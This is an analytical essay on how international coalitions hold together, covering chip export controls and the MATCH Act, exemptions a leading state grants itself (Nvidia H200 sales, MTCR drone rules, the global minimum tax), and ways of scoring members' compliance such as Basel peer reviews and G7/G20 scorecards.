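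The deal therefore cost everyone fairly little at first, which helps explain why it held. The United States also gave up less than it seemed to. The three American firms' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of such equipment shipped there from the United States in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Some early controls covered only goods exported from the United States, and industry sources told CSIS that firms had legally avoided them by moving production abroad.

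The boom has faded. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter.

### Where the three sets of rules differ

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 2022 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
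| Equipment | 11 advanced types, and nearly any tool for a plant making advanced chips | Certain advanced machines | 23 types |
| Aimed at China | Yes | No, officially neutral between countries | No, but sales to China face stricter licensing |
| Goods made or resold abroad | Often covered if made with US technology | Not covered | Not covered |
| Citizens helping advanced chip plants in China | Need a licence | No equivalent rule | Not covered if they live abroad |

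The table gives the original rules, and all three governments have since added to them. Some differences come from each country's laws. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that Japan would have to amend its foreign-trade act to cover citizens working abroad. When a firm re-exports Japanese equipment from another country, the ministry can rely only on the firm's goodwill. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch order country-neutral. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* notes that the order does not apply to shipments within the EU.

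CSIS found that allied governments generally have the legal power to control equipment that no international regime lists, so the gaps reflect how willing they are to act and how many officials they have to enforce the rules, as well as their laws.

### From exemption to compulsion

In October 2023 Washington began to fill the gaps itself by extending its own licensing to some older ASML machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two of these models. ASML then applied for licenses in The Hague instead of Washington, and the machines remained under export control.

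*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, went much further. It lets Washington claim authority over a foreign-made tool that contains even one chip, because the Bureau presumes that American equipment helped to make every chip. The rule exempts most exports from 33 listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. For some of the equipment, it also exempts any other country that has adopted equivalent controls.

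Of the exemptions, only the second directly rewards a contribution, as the licence exception of September 2024 does. The Bureau chose the listed countries because they belong to the export-control regimes and have the legal power to control the equipment. A listed country that stopped using that power would stay exempt until the US government changed the list.

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would work as follows.

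1. Within 90 days of the law's enactment, US agencies identify the equipment that China cannot make for itself and the plants that produce its advanced chips. They start pressing allies to control both straight away.
2. After 120 days they tell Congress which allies have not acted, and what further incentives might help.
3. After 240 days they either certify that every allied supplier has matching controls or list those that do not. Washington then imposes its own controls on equipment from the listed countries, directly or through the American parts inside it. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking steps that it can verify.
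4. If an ally complies later, Washington may lift the controls. If the ally then weakens its rules, including through the way it grants licences, Washington must restore them within 60 days.
5. The law expires after five years.

Under this scheme, an ally gains nothing by signing a declaration, and it can still face the penalty if it adopts a strict law but then approves every application. This makes the scheme a better test than the 2024 list. But step 4 promises little to an ally that complies late, because "may" leaves the decision to Washington. The bill also lets Washington cancel allies' existing exemptions, so partners who thought they had earned them will reasonably wonder how long the next reward would last.

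On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened one provision to let firms service restricted machines in China with US permission. If the act becomes law this month with the 240-day deadline unchanged, that deadline will fall around August 2027.

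The Dutch government had already called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It then rejected the softer version too and would consider how to resist the law if it passes (Bloomberg, relayed by Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*). The EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*. Global Times is a Chinese Communist Party newspaper and had every reason to play up the quarrel. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, the White House has told the Europeans that the bill is Congress's idea, and the bill's lead sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, refuses to change it to protect European industry.

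IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The American firm Applied Materials depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does, so the United States would lose sales too. By Martin's argument, that makes the demand more credible than Reagan's in 1982. The Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China weakens that credibility, although Congress is trying to restrict Nvidia in the same defence act.

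The threat may well lead the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules, since neither country can easily remove American parts from its machines. But I would not expect them to enforce those rules with much enthusiasm. A reluctant licensing office can investigate slowly and approve doubtful applications, and Washington would have to detect this from abroad.

### Which incentives reward contribution

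The simplest test of an incentive is what a member would still receive in the second year if it signed and then did nothing.

| Incentive | What earns it | What happens if the member slackens |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal trade access | Joining, or proving compliance from outside | The members can suspend its trade rights |
| Montreal fund | Carrying out an approved project | It can lose later payments |
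| Staying off the FATF grey list | Passing laws and showing that they work | It risks listing after the next review |
| Secrecy in the 2023 chip deal | Agreeing in private | Nothing automatic |
| 2024 US exemption for listed countries | Being on the list | Nothing until Washington edits the list |
| 2024 US exemption for other countries | Adopting equivalent controls | It no longer qualifies |
| Relief under the MATCH Act, April text | Controls with the same practical effect | US controls return within 60 days |

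The fund is the easiest arrangement for a technology coalition without a treaty to copy, because donors need only agree among themselves to pay for finished work. Access to chips or equipment can work the same way if the supplier grants it for a fixed term and renews it after checking what the member has done. The coalition should reserve penalties for members whose shortfall would undo everyone else's effort. The leader should accept the same rule, at visible cost to its own firms, before asking others to accept it.

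## When the leading state exempts itself

A leading state may ask its partners to accept a rule and then exempt itself. In December 2025 the United States signed the Pax Silica declaration with its first partners. That same month President Trump said Nvidia could sell China an AI chip that American rules had until then barred from sale there. The United States has also reinterpreted the guidelines of a missile-control regime to sell more drones, and it has won special terms for its companies under the global minimum tax. Defenders of each exemption argue that a rigid rule would have done more harm.

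### Why a leader's exemption costs more

In the ten-state example, each contribution costs the contributor 5 and is worth 2 to every state. If a small member stops contributing, the others lose only 2 each, and any three of them still gain by continuing to contribute together.

Suppose instead that the main supplier of the machine stops refusing to sell it. The hostile army can now buy from that state, so each remaining refusal achieves less. If a refusal is worth only 1 to each state, the smallest group that gains by contributing rises from three states to six. If it is worth 0.5, all nine states together get 4.5 each at a cost of 5 each, and they would do better to sell. When a refusal is worth 1, a member that shirks gains 4 instead of 3, so a club benefit worth 4 only just offsets that gain, even if the others catch every shirker.

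When the leader exempts itself, it also gives the other members an argument for doing the same. Non-binding texts rely on phrases such as "strong presumption", and members learn what a phrase means in practice partly from how the leader applies it. The others can treat a small member's stretched reading as a breach, but the leader's can become the ordinary one.

A leading state that exempts itself also finds it harder to object when its allies want exemptions too. The CoCom allies called the United States hypocritical for vetoing their sales while requesting the most exceptions itself. European governments defied Reagan over the Soviet gas pipeline after he had protected American grain farmers.

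Control over supply and enforcement matters more here than size, so a Dutch exemption for ASML's machines would do the same kind of damage.

### Nvidia's H200 chips

The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Under a rule published on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions.

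- Exports must not reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.
- Buyers must screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The U.S. government collects the 25 percent fee as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them into the United States before sending them to China.

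Jeffrey Kessler, the administration official in charge of export controls, defended the change, saying that controls should adapt to technology and that supervised sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American firms out of China could help their Chinese competitors. The H200 is also two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. These are serious arguments, but a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could make much the same case for selling its older machines.

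Allied governments seem to have said little about the decision in public, and most of the criticism came from analysts. Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the policy was "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." SIPRI warned in June 2026 that using export controls to win trade concessions from China erodes trust and gives other states a reason to do the same. It also noted that the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. Partners therefore saw Washington bargaining with China over controls while cutting back discussion with them.

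Few of the chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing did not want them. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each firm is thought to have had American approval for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

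In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia nevertheless sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the product family that includes the H200. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

On 16 November Washington issued new rules to keep advanced American chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed H200 chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. She told CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere, according to Minval's *Nvidia больше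 не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, so the product's age may explain the halt as well as politics does.

Under the new rules, a data centre in a friendly country could lose its supply of advanced American chips by renting computing power to a Chinese firm. This was awkward for partners because Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy H200s directly.

### The missile regime and large drones

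Seven countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and 35 now belong to it. Members agree to restrain exports of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The strictest rule covers "Category I" systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* traces both numbers to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A weapons laboratory had estimated the lightest warhead a new nuclear state would build, and 500 kilograms was near the low end of that estimate. The 300-kilometre range was about the shortest that would interest planners in Korea.

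Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports and authorise them "only on rare occasions", with binding assurances from the buyer. But the decision to export remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". The Guidelines do not apply to manned aircraft.

By the late 2010s this rule covered large, slow surveillance and attack drones, such as the American Reaper, and China was selling its own. In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which generally carries no presumption of denial. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, describes more than two years of talks, including five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. He writes that many partners supported the proposal but that the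 regime's consensus rule let a few hold it up. SIPRI's *The MTCR at a Crossroads* (2022) names Russia as the main opponent.

On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own. Ford argued that this was consistent with the Guidelines because a presumption is not a prohibition, just as the presumption of innocence does not mean that nobody can be convicted. In his view, the partners had wrongly come to treat it as a ban. He also stressed that officials would still review each sale and that exports of production facilities would remain prohibited.

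One weakness in the comparison is that courts overturn the presumption of innocence one defendant at a time, while the 2020 policy overturned the presumption of denial for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "rare occasions".

The Biden administration kept the policy and made further changes in January 2025. According to the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025), officials gained more freedom to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners. The administration also seems to have narrowed the ban on exporting production facilities to cover only complete ones.

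On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter jets. An official told Reuters that the aim was for the United States to lead the drone market and stop leaving it to Turkey and China. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change could also allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

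The 2025 reading is further from the text than Ford's 2020 reading. Ford relied on the discretion that the Guidelines give each government. The 2025 policy instead treats drones like manned aircraft, although Category I expressly includes drones.

The United States said in 2020 that it looked forward to all the partners adopting its new standard, according to Janes. No partner seems to have announced doing so, but the partners hardly protested either. SIPRI describes the international response to the 2020 policy as muted. It also found no partner that had publicly questioned two other American decisions, to lift range limits on South Korean missiles and to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles. China, which is not a member, criticised the Australian deal.

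The silence may partly reflect self-interest, because several partners benefit from the looser rules. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney expects Australia to gain easier access to American missiles and drones, and Australian defence firms to gain work.

It is also hard to tell which country weakened the rule first. American officials say they are catching up with China and Turkey, and Turkey is a member of the regime. If Turkish sales had already weakened the rule, the American exemption was partly a response. But the exemption also made it harder for Washington to urge restraint on Turkey.

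Critics had warned about precedent from the start. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The regime has not relaxed the rule for missiles, but the United States partly did so itself in January 2025, which suggests that a leading state may be the first to use the precedent it sets.

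Ford argued in defence that institutions that cannot adapt "risk shattering". The United States has stayed in the regime and still calls it important. An August 2026 rule eased exports of small drones but kept the controls at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. Some Americans would go much further, including CSIS's Tom Karako, who wants a presumption of approval for exports to close allies and would have the United States leave the regime if it cannot accommodate one.

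### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax grew out of work at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, on how to tax companies that do business digitally across borders. In 2021 governments agreed politically that large multinational groups should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they operate. No government had to pass the necessary law, so the rules include ways to collect the tax when some governments do not.

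Suppose a group's subsidiary earns 100 in a country that taxes it 5. Leaving aside some allowances, the group owes a further 10.

1. The country where the subsidiary operates can collect the 10 through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If that country does not collect it either, other countries where the group operates can do so under the undertaxed profits rule.

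This made the agreement close to self-enforcing, because a government that stayed out left revenue for others to collect. It also let foreign governments tax American groups on profits that the United States had chosen not to tax at 15 percent.

Congress responded by threatening a new tax in its 2025 tax and spending bill, aimed at foreign measures that lawmakers considered unfair, including parts of the minimum tax. In June the G7 agreed to exempt American multinational groups, and Congress dropped the proposal, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*.

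On 5 January 2026 the 147 jurisdictions in the negotiations accepted the "side-by-side" terms. A group whose parent is in a country with a qualifying tax system can choose to owe nothing under the second and third steps, for tax years starting in 2026 or later. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) gives the strength of existing US tax law as the justification. Other countries can qualify, but only the United States had done so when the terms came out, according to RSM. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups, according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*.

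The table shows who collects the missing 10 in the example.

| Does the subsidiary's country have a top-up tax? | European parent | US parent, original rules | US parent, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | That country | That country | That country |
| No | The parent's country | Other countries where the group operates | Nobody, under the global rules |

The US may still collect something in the last case through its own tax on foreign profits.

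The exemption also gives a low-tax country that competes for American investment some reason to consider repealing its top-up tax. Under the original rules, repeal did not help foreign investors, who would have paid the 10 elsewhere, but now it could save an American group money.

The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called the deal "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation", and the European Commission said that it would stabilise the system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package* (2026). The OECD's business advisory group was glad to avoid retaliatory taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026), which also described "significant carveouts for US groups". Accounting Times was blunter in the title of its report, *US wins preferential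 treatment under ‘side-by-side’ OECD global minimum tax rules* (2026). Governments that had just given way had reasons to sound pleased, so their praise is weak evidence that the terms are good.

### Evidence that an exemption saves or hollows out a coalition

Leaders will always say that flexibility kept them in. Four kinds of evidence help to check this.

- **A real alternative.** The leader had taken a concrete step towards leaving or retaliating, such as a bill in its legislature.
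- **Consent.** The other members accepted the terms before they took effect, or at least most of them did.
- **Limits.** The exemption has a defined scope, and the leader cannot widen it alone.
- **Later conduct.** In the next year or two the other members keep to the rule, and do not ask for the same exemption or quietly relax enforcement.

Members' later conduct is the most informative evidence, but it becomes available last. It can also mislead, because members may follow a rule for reasons unrelated to the leading state.

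The H200 decision does worst. The restrictions were US national rules, so there was no agreement that the United States might have left without an exemption. The closest version of the usual defence is that some sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, but that does not explain how the decision helps hold partners together. Partners did not consent to it, and Washington can rewrite the regulation that caps quantities. The tariff money also goes to the US Treasury, so Washington gains revenue from each sale while asking other governments to forgo theirs.

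Partners do not appear to have followed Washington's decision. The EU lengthened its list of controlled chips in November 2026, and the Dutch dispute with Washington has been about the MATCH Act. The decision has therefore not seriously weakened the chip controls yet. But sales stayed small because Beijing refused to import the chips, and a coalition cannot count on the buyer to limit the damage. So far, the decision has probably hurt Washington's standing when it asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales.

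The 2020 US exemption for drones looks like adaptation. The United States had tried for more than two years to amend the rule by agreement, many partners wanted the amendment, and the new policy covered only drones below a set speed. Wassenaar members got around Russia's veto in a similar way, though they were adding controls. The later US changes had weaker claims to consent, and by 2025 the United States had loosened its reading of the rule three times without the regime's agreement. The MTCR still meets, and SIPRI reports that the export-control regimes were still updating their lists in 2025, but the presumption of denial, the MTCR's strictest commitment, has weakened.

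The tax exemption has the strongest case. Congress had a retaliatory tax in a pending bill, all 147 jurisdictions agreed to the terms, and other countries can qualify under published criteria. The United States also could not have exempted its companies alone, because other governments collect the tax, and those that have enacted the rules have promised to implement the change (EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026)). Still, the other countries' consent was weaker because they gave it under threat, and the exemption removed the penalty that made staying out expensive for the largest economy.

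Whether the deal saved the minimum tax will depend on what other governments do with their own laws. If low-tax countries keep their domestic top-up taxes, American groups will still pay at least 15 percent there. If several repeal them, or if other large economies with weaker tax systems obtain the same status, the minimum will apply mainly to companies whose governments did not negotiate an exemption.

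## Checking whether members do what they signed

Most of the rewards and penalties that hold a coalition together depend on someone noticing what each member has done. In one version of the ten-state example, the others had to catch a shirker more than three-quarters of the time. Governments rarely announce that they have done less than they promised, and many promises are so vague that it is hard to say when a member has broken one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank capital, has worked on this problem since 2012, and a research group at the University of Toronto has scored whether members keep their G20 summit promises since 2008. Their experience supports a fairly simple method.

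### A method for scoring delivery

1. Turn each promise into an act that an outsider could observe. "Strengthen cooperation on export controls" might become "require a licence for every machine on the common list". If nobody can name such an act, nobody can score the promise, and the members should find that out before they sign.
2. Record what each member already does on the day it signs, and set a date for the act.
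3. On that date, give each member 0 if it has done nothing, 1 if it has adopted the rule or the budget, and 2 if officials are applying the rule or spending the money.
4. For every score below 2, find out why.
5. Score the same promises again a year later.

Here is a made-up example with four members and the licensing promise.

| Member | On signing | A year later | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
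| A | Licensing system works | No change | 2 | 0 |
| B | No law | Law passed, no licensing officers yet | 1 | +1 |
| C | Law passed but not in force | No change; the minister wants neighbours to go first | 1 | 0 |
| D | Licensing system works | Law still in force, but the officers have moved to other work | 1 | −1 |

The four scores add up to 5 on both dates, so the average stays the same even though B is catching up and D is dropping out. The average also includes A's licensing system, which the coalition can't take credit for because A had it before signing.

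B, C and D have the same score for different reasons. B cannot do more yet, and money or trained officers would help. D looks unwilling. Offering help is a simple way to tell B's problem from D's, since a member that lacks staff will probably accept and one that has lost interest will find reasons not to. C could act now but does not want to act alone, so it needs a common start date.

### How the Basel Committee reviews its members

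The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force, but members promise to write them into their own rules. The most important is Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis and sets how much capital banks need to absorb losses. The Committee uses members' own reports to track whether they adopt each standard on time. It also runs peer reviews, following its *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025).

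1. The jurisdiction assesses itself.
2. Experts from other members compare its rules with the standard line by line and list the gaps. A second assessor checks the first one's list.
3. They estimate how far each gap changes the reported capital ratios of a sample of banks, which normally holds at least 60 percent of the relevant banking assets. They use judgement for gaps they cannot quantify, and for gaps that could become important within three years.
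4. The jurisdiction comments on the draft, but the assessors do not negotiate the findings with it.
5. The Committee approves the report by consensus. If a member still disagrees, its view goes into a footnote.

Under Step 5, a member that objects cannot block the report's release, which avoids the problem Russia's veto causes in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The assessors grade each component of the rules and then the whole.

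| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or on fair competition between banks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer, though the new name also sounds milder.

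In December 2014 the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* rated the EU materially non-compliant overall. It rated 8 of 14 components compliant and 4 largely compliant. One was materially non-compliant, mainly because of how banks using their own models treated loans to companies and governments. The last was non-compliant because the EU had exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge for the risk that the other party's credit worsens. The United States was rated largely compliant the same day, and Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had passed.

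Under the Committee's present method, assessors may not offset a gap in one area with a strict rule in another, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one notch above the worst component. A simple average, with 3 points for a compliant component, 2 for largely compliant, 1 for materially non-compliant and 0 for the worst grade, would have given the EU a respectable-sounding 33 points out of 42, or 79 percent.

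Members also have a reason to correct their rules, since an amendment finished before the review's cut-off date counts towards the grade. According to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, national authorities had dealt with most of the 98 flaws the reviews had identified, though a few were slow. That is good evidence that peer review can change written rules. The assessors do not check whether banks follow those rules, so in the method above they can tell a 0 from a 1 but not a 1 from a 2.

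### How the last Basel III rules slipped

The Basel Committee published the final parts of Basel III between 2017 and 2019. Members were to apply them from January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to January 2023 because of Covid-19. Three of the largest financial centres were late. According to the Committee, by the end of September 2025 the revised credit-risk standard was in force in around 80 percent of jurisdictions, and the market-risk standard, which covers trading losses, in nearly 40 percent.

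| | Steps so far | Start date, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | First proposal in July 2023, replacement proposal in March 2026 | None announced |
| United Kingdom | Final rules in January 2026 | January 2027, or January 2028 for banks' own market-risk models |
| European Union | Everything except market risk in force since January 2025 | January 2027 for market risk, with any rise in capital offset until the end of 2029 |

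In the United States, the content of the rules changed as well as the date. The 2023 proposal would have raised core capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for the banks it covered, and a 2024 plan would have raised them by 9 percent for the very largest (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). The 2026 package would lower them by up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 package also changes a surcharge on the biggest banks, but the proposals have clearly shifted from raising requirements to lowering them. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor behind the 2023 version, opposed the new one. Counting other recent changes, he put the cut for the biggest banks at close to 6 percent,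 or $60 billion (American Banker, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The 2026 proposal contained no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed expected to finish shortly.

Britain delayed its own start by a year to see what the Americans would do, according to JD Supra. The EU postponed its market-risk rules twice and could not legally do so again. In June 2026 the European Commission therefore let the rules start in January 2027 but added a multiplier that offsets any increase in capital. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* treats this as a delay, while the banks' trade association, AFME (2026), welcomed it as implementation. A check on whether the EU applies the rules will find that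 it does from January, but banks will not hold more capital because of them before 2030. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission was still working on permanent changes on 3 December.

Under the Committee's handbook, a member that has not published final rules by the review's reference date is non-compliant by default until it does. Any transitional relief that the standard does not provide for counts as a gap, so the EU's multiplier should count as one. But the Committee's timetable appears to put the EU and US reviews of these rules in the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the agreed start.

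Earlier reviews might not have helped much, because the Committee published each member's progress throughout and everybody knew who was late. An October 2025 interim review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, found that implementation was not fully timely and consistent despite active monitoring (Mondaq). All three have expert regulators. Like member C in the example, each fears that its banks will lose business if it moves first. A coalition with the same problem could agree that obligations start for everyone once members with, say, two-thirds of the market have adopted the rules. Members would then have less reason to wait for one large state, although that state could still delay the start if the others couldn't reach the threshold without it.

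### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto do not need governments' permission, because they work from public information. After each summit they select some of the leaders' commitments and give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage:

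percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

If every member complies only partly, the average score is 0, which is published as 50 percent. A figure of 75 percent can mean that half the members complied fully and the other half complied partly.

G7 members' compliance with their commitments from the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, averaged 92 percent in the final assessment, according to the G7 Research Group. The EU and Britain led with 98 percent, and the United States came last with 75. Average compliance with commitments from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, was 75 percent on 28 December 2025, 13 points lower than at the same stage a year earlier, according to *G7 France*, a book of briefings for the 2026 summit. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers the period up to 1 June 2026. G20 members averaged 70 percent on their 2024 promises,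 according to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

These averages depend heavily on which promises the leaders made and which ones the researchers picked. The researchers scored 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis and 13 from Rio. The selection changes every year, so a fall of 13 points may partly reflect a harder set of promises.

Members score well on easy promises. In Rio the leaders said that their fiscal policies would "safeguard fiscal sustainability" and "remain growth-friendly". Fifteen of the 21 members received full marks for this, including Argentina, France and Russia, whose public finances differed greatly. The average score was 83 percent. In *G7 France*, Dobson found that the G7's consistently high scores on development came from easy actions within the leaders' direct control.

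The results from Kananaskis show the same pattern. By December 2025, the six digital commitments that the group scored averaged 83 percent, while the trade commitment, a promise to establish standards-based markets for critical minerals, scored 25 percent. Its interim score was bound to be low because changing who buys what from whom takes governments longer and costs more. It is still the more informative score for judging a supply-chain coalition, and the overall score of 75 percent obscures it.

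A coalition can correct for much of this by publishing the baseline next to the score. If 14 of 21 members already did what the promise requires on the day they signed, then 15 a year later is a gain of only one. Publishing the baseline also answers Barrett's objection that states may promise only what they would have done anyway.

### Reports from companies

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Those organisations describe how they apply the code through a reporting framework run by the OECD. Because companies, not states, file the reports, they cannot show whether a government has kept a promise. States that adopted the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI did make a political commitment to use their best efforts to carry it out, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and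 colleagues, 2026) explains. That commitment would fail the first step of the method, because outsiders cannot observe "best efforts".

The company reports would become useful for judging states if each government promised that its main developers would file every year. Observers could then compare the number of firms that reported with the number that should have. A rise in the number of reports alone would prove little, since ten small firms may have joined while the most important developer stopped. Companies also write the reports themselves, so the framework would need outside assessors to check them, as Basel's peer teams check the self-assessment that begins a review.

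### Comparing a body with its own past

A scorecard of individual members' promises will miss some of what matters in a coalition. Julia Gray, who earlier counted "zombie" organisations, has proposed a way to judge the body as a whole. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) compares an organisation's meetings, and separately its activities, with its own recent pattern, because organisations differ too much for a single benchmark. Activities are the things it exists to produce, such as decisions, reports or monitoring. Together, the two comparisons place the organisation in one of four states.

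| | Fewer meetings | About the same | More meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less activity** | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| **Same activity** | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| **More activity** | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

A body that has stayed at a low level for years also counts as stagnant, so the analyst has to look at the level as well as the trend.

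Gray's last step is to ask what is holding the body back. Either its members will not authorise action, in which case it usually meets regularly but produces little, or they want action that the staff cannot deliver. More money or a new organisational structure does not settle disagreements between members or make them willing to act.

The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation is Gray's best example of an organisation surviving stagnation. The United States set it up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. By the late 1950s the aid had wound down and talks on a European free trade area had failed, but members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with new work on economic data and country reviews.

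It would be easy to make the opposite mistake with the Caribbean Community and call it healthy because it steadily produces meetings, plans and communiqués. Observers have complained for years that members do not follow through on them, and members often send delegates with no authority to commit their governments. Gray is clear that the four states do not measure effectiveness, which needs its own criteria.

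Counting outputs can also mislead for technology coalitions. The Wassenaar Arrangement still meets and revises its lists every year, so it looks active, even though members adopted their controls on advanced chips outside it. The analyst therefore has to weigh outputs by importance, which brings back some of the judgement that the grid was meant to reduce. A coalition in its first year has no past outputs to compare with, so the best substitute is its own work plan, if it has published one.

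### Warning signs

Each of these signs can appear in a healthy coalition too.

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings continue but decide less | The OEEC in the late 1950s | Members may be working out a new purpose |
| A member postpones and cites another member's inaction | Britain and the EU waiting for the United States on Basel III | A shared shock, such as Covid-19, can justify one delay for everyone |
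| A member adopts the rule and cancels its effect | The EU's market-risk multiplier | Real transitions also begin this way, and end on the date set |
| The average holds up while the hardest promise goes undone | G7 critical minerals, 25 percent | The hard promise may simply take longer |
| Members send junior delegates or none | Caribbean Community meetings | The absence may be a quarrel with the host |
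| Reports come only from volunteers | The Hiroshima framework | New schemes often start with volunteers |

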